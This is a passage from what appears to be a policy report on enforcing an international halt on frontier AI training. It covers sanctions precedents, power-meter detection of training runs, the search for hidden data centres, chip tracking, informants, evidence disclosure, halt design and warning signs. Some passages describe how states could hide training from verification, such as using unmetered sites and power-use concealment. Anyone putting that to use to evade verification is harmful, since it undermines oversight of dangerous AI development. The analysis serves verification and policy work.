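Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for these missing cases. He analysed data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. After that, sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way, but the threat deterred other states from starting them.

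Miller's explanation is that governments consider the likely sanctions beforehand. A state that depends heavily on the United States has a lot to lose, so it doesn't start. Only isolated states with little to lose go ahead, and when sanctions fail to stop them, sanctions in general look useless.

Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discussed Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, and largely accepted that American sanctions had worked when the threat was credible and the state depended on the United States. They were less sure that sanctions deserved so much of the credit, because the Soviet Union was also trying to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and countries that exported nuclear technology began to restrict their sales at about the same time. Coe also argued that rewards for giving up a programme should work about as well as threats, if they are equally large and credible.

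Miller's findings suggest that many countries that lack frontier AI and rely on American chips and trade will probably never start training it if they know the penalties in advance. The findings are less encouraging about China and the United States, because their developers are already training frontier models and neither country depends on the other the way South Korea and Taiwan depended on Washington. Miller's results also can't show how many of the deterred states would otherwise have pursued nuclear weapons in secret, because he studied whether states pursued them at all, openly or in secret.

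### Detecting training at known sites

The Soviet military could expect to keep its programme secret partly because the treaty did not provide for inspections. Proposed AI agreements usually do, and recent research gives a rough idea of how well those inspections might work.

The best detection results are for data centres that inspectors already know about. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. Answering users' questions does not produce the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to recognise this rhythm with a power meter that the site's operator doesn't control.

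If the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the strongest concealment Kimpson and colleagues tried, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, the operator also needed between 93% and 267% more computation to get an equally good model while using that concealment.

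Even half of that 87% would be roughly enough to deter the doubtful state in the example. A power meter also reveals very little about the model, so a government might accept one at a site where it would refuse foreign inspectors. And the sender could publish the readings without exposing an informant, so other countries could more easily check a later accusation.

These results come from simulated power data, though, and readings from a real data centre may be messier. Other computing with a similar pattern of power use can be mistaken for training. The main limitation is that the method works only at sites with a power meter, so a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to train at a site without one.

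### Finding hidden data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling what known data centres do, tracking newly made chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider the search for hidden chips the weakest part. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

A data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit, draws around 10 megawatts. Satellites can find most sites of that size or larger if nobody is trying to hide them, but are much less reliable for smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state does try to hide a site, nobody can rule out secret sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

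Sales and ownership records help limit how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably not in secret data centres, and some presumably belong to small companies that nobody has had a reason to look for.

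At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the November 2025 draft, and more than nine months to complete a run a hundred times larger. A hidden site of that size could therefore easily exceed the limit but would struggle to match what the leading developers were doing before the halt. This gap will narrow as researchers learn to train equally good models with less computation.

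Koopmanschap and Barten note that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also considered only what is technically possible, not legal obstacles or objections about sovereignty. Those objections could be severe after a halt on undisclosed evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that tracking chips is more promising than hunting for secret data centres. They found that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. A government angered by the halt is unlikely to grant that access.

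### Relying on people to talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to them. These three technical methods can probably be evaded until researchers have made substantial progress. The other three, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage, need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

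An engineer who thinks the halt is a foreign trick is more willing to take part in secret training and less willing to report it. Undisclosed evidence could therefore lower both p, the officials' belief in the danger, and q, the chance of detection, although the formula treats them as independent. In the example, a fall in q from 30% to 10% would raise the advantage of continuing from about 0.7 to 1.7.

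Loyalty and fear kept staff at dozens of Soviet institutes quiet about their biological weapons work for years before Pasechnik defected. AI researchers may be more inclined to talk, because many already worry publicly about the technology. A halt would give those researchers a reason to inform on colleagues who violated it, provided they believed the evidence behind it was real.

Secret research is even harder to find than secret training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more computing power, which makes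 them easier to notice.

Scher reviewed 28 ways to verify limits on research and judged whistleblowers and intelligence gathering likely to be the most effective against secret projects. Both become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because a project needs fewer people who might reveal it. Scher also guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That guess seems plausible for companies and universities but is of little use for a project that the government runs itself, because its staff would not risk arrest.

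A forecaster should estimate the chance of secret research separately from the chance of a large secret training run. Some forbidden research would almost certainly continue after any halt, with or without official approval, and outsiders could rarely prove it. A state that had let inspectors meter its data centres and count its chips would face a serious risk of detection if it attempted a large run. If the state had refused both measures, outsiders would depend mainly on spies and informants, and several years without a report of secret training would be only weak evidence that there was none.

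## Choosing a form of halt that provokes less resistance

A government that resents a halt is unlikely to let foreigners meter its data centres, so a sender that worries about secret training has reason to limit the resentment. The sender can't change how people in the target state feel about AI or foreigners, but it can decide who gives the order, whether its own developers stop too, what other demands come with the halt, who sees the evidence, whether the target state can test the claim behind the halt, and how the halt begins and ends. Nobody has tested these choices on an AI halt, so the evidence comes mostly from sanctions and nuclear inspections, and for some choices there is hardly any.

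### Who gives the order

Countries may accept an order more readily from an organisation they belong to. Corda (2026), in *In-Group We Trust, No More?*, tested this on sanctions meant to protect democracy in Africa between 1990 and 2021. Some came only from outsiders such as the United States or the European Union, while others also involved a regional organisation, such as the African Union or the West African bloc ECOWAS. For each year a country was under such sanctions, Corda recorded whether they achieved their aim, counting partial successes and negotiated settlements.

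The odds of success were about four times as high when a regional organisation took part, after adjustment for the target's wealth, military spending, conflicts and other differences. Corda found no sign that harsher sanctions worked better. Members know a group's rules when they join, expect the group to treat everyone alike, and can give way to neighbours with less humiliation. In Togo, for example, European pressure in the mid-1990s failed to bring reform. In 2005 Faure Gnassingbé took power unconstitutionally after his father's death, and ECOWAS and then the African Union imposed sanctions. He stepped down and allowed an election, which he won.

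The advantage disappeared after 2014. Late that year both organisations failed to suspend Burkina Faso after its president's overthrow, and Zimbabwe and Chad later escaped sanctions too. When the two organisations punished Guinea for a coup in September 2021, critics pointed to Chad, which the African Union had spared six months earlier. An international AI body could lose its standing in the same way if it halted developers in one country on evidence it had overlooked in another. Corda also notes that regional organisations look like agents of foreign powers when they follow outsiders instead of acting first. A last-minute endorsement from an international body would therefore add little legitimacy to an American finding.

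These results apply only loosely to a halt. Corda could not test sanctions by African organisations alone, because outsiders nearly always joined in. A new military government badly needs its neighbours' recognition, whereas China and the United States belong to no regional organisation with comparable influence over them. The closest equivalent for them is a joint decision under an agreement both have signed.

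A friendly sender may also accept smaller concessions. Sanctions that involved African organisations improved political rights more often than sanctions by several outsiders did, but not civil liberties. Mediators can accept an imperfect election, but a halt may achieve nothing if it lets one large training run continue.

### Whether the sender stops too

A reciprocal halt makes a selfish motive less plausible, which is why it raised the target's belief in the danger so much in the invented example of a rival's order. The drawback is that the sender gives up whatever its own developers would have achieved.

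The first article of the November 2025 draft binds every party, including the United States and China. But the draft allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. A country outside the agreement could reasonably see it as a cartel of chip owners, even if its members treat one another equally.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Under the paper's assumptions, both countries gain because the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development fall while neither loses its share of control. However, the pause lasts only if each country could respond in time to a secret advance by the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance would take less and less time. Fear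 of cheating could therefore end a reciprocal halt even if neither country had cheated. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses would help, and a shorter halt might too.

### Keeping chips and trade out of it

Amodei's slowdown essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI technology, although Amodei does not speak for the US government. A sender may therefore have to answer for demands its companies add. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, also pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so a company with something to sell is a poor choice to announce a halt.

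Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Washington could separate the halt from its existing technology controls without abolishing them. It could leave them out of the announcement and promise not to add new ones during the halt. In Steinberg and Tan's surveys, reminders of American technology restrictions made Chinese respondents less willing to cooperate, which suggests that this approach might work, but no experiment has tested it.

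The drawback is that China could keep buying whatever chips the existing rules allow, and more chips mean less time to react if China breaks the agreement. Separation can also fail for domestic reasons. If Congress passes new export controls a week after the halt begins, few people in Beijing will believe the timing is a coincidence.

### Who may see the evidence

In the 1990s Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia. The pictures were evidence of war crimes, but they also warned the people responsible, who went back and destroyed the graves. Carnegie and Carson call this a *disclosure dilemma* in *Secrets in Global Governance*. It arises only when publication would both help to prove that someone broke the rules and let others adapt in ways that harm whoever publishes.

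Removing the sensitive details is a poor solution because those details are often what would let anyone check the claim, and other governments know that the sender has a stake in the outcome. The sender can instead show the evidence to the target state's leaders, a few of its scientists, or an international body.

Showing leaders the evidence is quick and involves few people. But ministers can't judge a technical evaluation themselves, and they may distrust whatever a rival chooses to show them. An essay from CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, says even allies sometimes fear that the United States uses intelligence to manipulate their decisions.

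Scientists with security clearance could judge an evaluation properly, but they would need more than a brief look. Iran was shown its accusers' documents only on a screen, and could complain about that for years. The sender would have to accept that a few foreigners might learn part of a dangerous method. The scientists' own government might forbid them to say what they had read, or their colleagues might decide that the sender had fooled them. If the evidence came from an informant, the sender probably couldn't show it to them.

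Carnegie and Carson favour international bodies with a *confidentiality system*, meaning rules and equipment for keeping members' secrets. Such a body receives the evidence, has its own experts check it against other information, and publishes its conclusions without the sensitive parts. According to a review, *Briefly Noted* (2021), Carnegie and Carson collected data on 106 international organisations and found that almost half had some process for handling confidential material.

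For nuclear weapons, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tests its argument mainly on the IAEA, which began accepting intelligence from members about other members in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Carnegie and Carson combined new data on the intelligence governments gave the agency with an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that stronger protection for secrets led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

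The finding about sharing is easier to accept, because governments that trust a body with secrets have an obvious reason to send it more. The number of suspected facilities could also have fallen because the Cold War had just ended and inspectors gained new powers during the 1990s. The research also does not show that accused governments resist less. North Korea and Iran both faced evidence the agency had vetted, and both accused the agency of serving their enemies. A trusted body would probably do more to persuade third countries, and to get governments to share evidence, than to calm the accused state.

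A body with inspection powers can also use a confidential tip to choose where to look and then publish what its own inspectors find, as Carnegie and Carson describe. If the tip concerned a hidden data centre, the sender would never have to reveal the informant.

Such a body can lose its reputation through leaks. In 2012 someone passed the Associated Press a graph from the evidence on Iran. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that careless handling of such material would seriously compromise the agency's technical and political credibility. One official at an international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. Such break-ins may be tolerable for satellite pictures but not for instructions to make a pathogen, so an AI body might do better to hold only test results and leave the methods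 with the sender.

Governments also choose which secrets to share. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country, and *Briefly Noted* reports that this led the agency to scrutinize Iran more than Pakistan, an American ally. An AI body that depended on American intelligence would rarely hear about violations by American companies and would probably face accusations of double standards, like those made in Africa.

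In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to checking arms control agreements, despite the risks to spies and inspectors. No body with this experience exists for AI, and a new one would need years to build a record that includes rejecting bad evidence from powerful members. Until then, a sender can at least publish its reasons and the criteria it applied, though these only partly make up for the undisclosed evidence.

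### Letting the target state test the claim

If the claim is about what AI in general can do, the target state may be able to check it without seeing the sender's evidence. The two governments could agree on an evaluation and each run it on its own models. Chinese laboratories could probably do this, and an official in Beijing who wanted to comply could then cite a Chinese result.

The evaluation may reveal what to look for, so the sender would have to use harmless stand-in tasks and accept some loss of accuracy. The target's testers might also make too little effort, or their best model might be slightly too weak to show the danger. In either case, a negative result would discredit the halt. The governments should agree beforehand on the tasks, the amount of effort, the score that counts as dangerous, and what happens if their results differ. They could settle a disagreement by jointly testing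 a model whose weights anyone can download, since neither side could secretly alter it.

Finke warns that conditions for relaxing a limit usually measure the real danger less accurately when they are easy to verify, and that companies with money at stake will try to satisfy them whether or not doing so serves their purpose. A test that triggers a halt has the same weakness. If developers know the questions, they can train a model to fail the test and avoid the halt. Some of the questions would have to stay secret until the day of the test, perhaps chosen by someone from a third country.

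### Notice, an end date and a promise to correct mistakes

Public accusations can damage the rules they are supposed to defend. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity shows governments how common cheating is and makes each violation seem more threatening. Private notice also gives the target government a chance to answer before it has stirred up its own public. But in the 1993 dispute over the Yinhe, the United States approached China privately first, and China still made the quarrel public.

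Notice also gives a guilty government time to hide evidence. The sender should secure its satellite pictures or power readings before giving notice, and set a short deadline. Giving notice of a capability finding carries less of this risk because there is no site to clean up, although a developer might rush to finish a training run before the halt begins.

Finke recommends that a halt last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Everybody can tell when a date has arrived, and treaties have used fixed terms before. But developers can spend the halt preparing to develop rapidly once it ends, and companies will lobby hard as the date approaches. When the evidence is secret, an end date has the added benefit of making the sender argue its case again to get an extension. A target state is also more likely to believe that a halt is temporary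 if it expires automatically than if the sender has to agree to lift it.

The sender should also say what it will do if it is wrong. An AI company would claim far more than the $13 million that China demanded, and did not get, over the Yinhe. Renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and leaving them idle for 60 days, for example, would cost the company $288 million, though it could reduce the loss by using them to serve customers. The sender could put such a sum in a neutral bank beforehand and promise to publish any correction as prominently as the accusation.

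No study shows that such a promise reduces backlash, and a legislature might refuse to fund it. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a mistake, because failing to find the danger doesn't prove it was never there. The simplest rule would make the sender pay if the agreed tests come out negative in both countries.

### The same halt designed badly and better

American testers might find that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and expect Chinese developers to have a similar model within months. Washington could then try to stop those developers in either of these ways.

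| Choice | Badly designed | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The US president alone | Both presidents, through their AI dialogue |
| Who stops | Chinese developers | Chinese and American developers on the same day |
| Other demands | New chip controls in the same speech | No new chip controls during the halt |
| Who sees the evidence | Only American officials | Six Chinese scientists see the results, and the public gets the reasons and criteria |
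| Can China test the claim? | No | Both countries run an agreed test on their own models |
| How it begins and ends | A televised accusation, no end date, no provision for error | Two weeks' private notice, a 90-day limit, correction and payment if the tests are negative |

In the bad version, Chinese officials learn about the halt from a televised speech that also cuts China's supply of chips. They know that American companies would gain from the halt. An official who is privately worried about the virus has no evidence to show colleagues. Beijing would probably refuse openly within days and might restrict rare earth exports. It would have little need to train in secret, since it would never have promised to stop.

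In the better version, an American envoy explains the finding privately, and the six scientists spend a week with the test results. They can't copy the results, but they can ask for more tests and watch them. Meanwhile, a Chinese institute runs the agreed evaluation on its own model. If that model also reaches the dangerous score, the halt no longer depends on American evidence, and Beijing can present the halt as a Chinese decision made with the United States as an equal.

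The institute's model might instead fall short. The scientists would then have to rely on tests of the American model, and they might suspect its developer of altering the answers, since US agencies have publicly advised companies to alter the answers they give suspected copiers. An American company could also sue and keep training, which would end the reciprocity the offer depends on. If either happened, Beijing might accept the halt in public but let a military laboratory keep training as insurance. The better design therefore makes open refusal less likely but does not rule out secret training, and Washington has to stop its own developers for 90 days to test it.

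If Washington can make only some of these improvements, it should probably start by halting its own developers and leaving out the chip controls, because Chinese complaints in 2026 were mostly about rivalry. The agreed test would come next. This ranking is a judgement, since no study compares the choices.

### Early signs of trouble

The most useful warning sign is probably a government reducing inspectors' access, especially to sites it had already opened, as when North Korea blocked the IAEA's swabs in 1994. A single refusal on commercial grounds is harder to interpret. When South Korea withheld shipbuilding costs in a trade dispute with the European Union, Carnegie and Carson note, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting its firms or hiding a violation. A forecaster should look at what the government offers in place of the access it refuses. A government that turns away inspectors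 but accepts a power meter is still allowing a test that could expose a violation.

A notice of withdrawal suggests open refusal. Some treaties require a departing state to explain which extraordinary events made it leave, so the text is worth reading closely. The state holding the evidence may be able to save the agreement by disclosing more if the complaint is about secrecy, but disclosure won't help if the complaint is about military threats or chips. Finke based the recommended four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so a notice is much more serious if a large site is already half built when it arrives.

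Governments can also pass blocking laws, which forbid companies to obey foreign restrictions or to hand data to foreign investigators. China and the European Union already have laws that do some of this. Under a new one aimed at the halt, engineers who cooperate with inspectors would risk punishment, and whistleblowers might be deterred. Because a law usually takes weeks or months to draft, there may be some warning.

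Unexplained computing projects are the most direct sign that training is continuing in secret, but also the easiest to misread. A forecaster might notice a new building with a power connection of 10 megawatts or more, a chip buyer with no obvious customers, or well-known researchers who leave a company and don't say where they are going. All of these also happen in ordinary times, so analysts should count them for a year or so before a halt if they can. Otherwise, they may mistake the normal level for a response to the halt.

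### Telling staged anger from a change of policy

China's reaction to Amodei's essay shows that angry press commentary doesn't always signal a change in policy. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", but the foreign ministry's reply was milder, and ABC News noted that the two presidents were due to discuss AI ten days later. The talks continued. China's minister of state security had also recently called for faster work on managing AI security risks.

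A forecaster should therefore give most weight to actions that require the government to give something up or are hard to reverse, such as cancelling a meeting, recalling experts from a joint test, expelling inspectors or funding a new programme. Words matter more when a senior leader makes a specific promise, such as never to stop training, because Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese respondents punished failure to carry out explicit threats but forgave bluster. It would also be a bad sign if the government tolerated large street protests.

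These clues are better signs of open refusal than of covert continuation. A government that has decided to train in secret has good reason to sound calm, attend every meeting and praise the agreement. A state that makes angry speeches but still lets inspectors read its power meters is less worrying than a friendly one whose meters keep breaking down.
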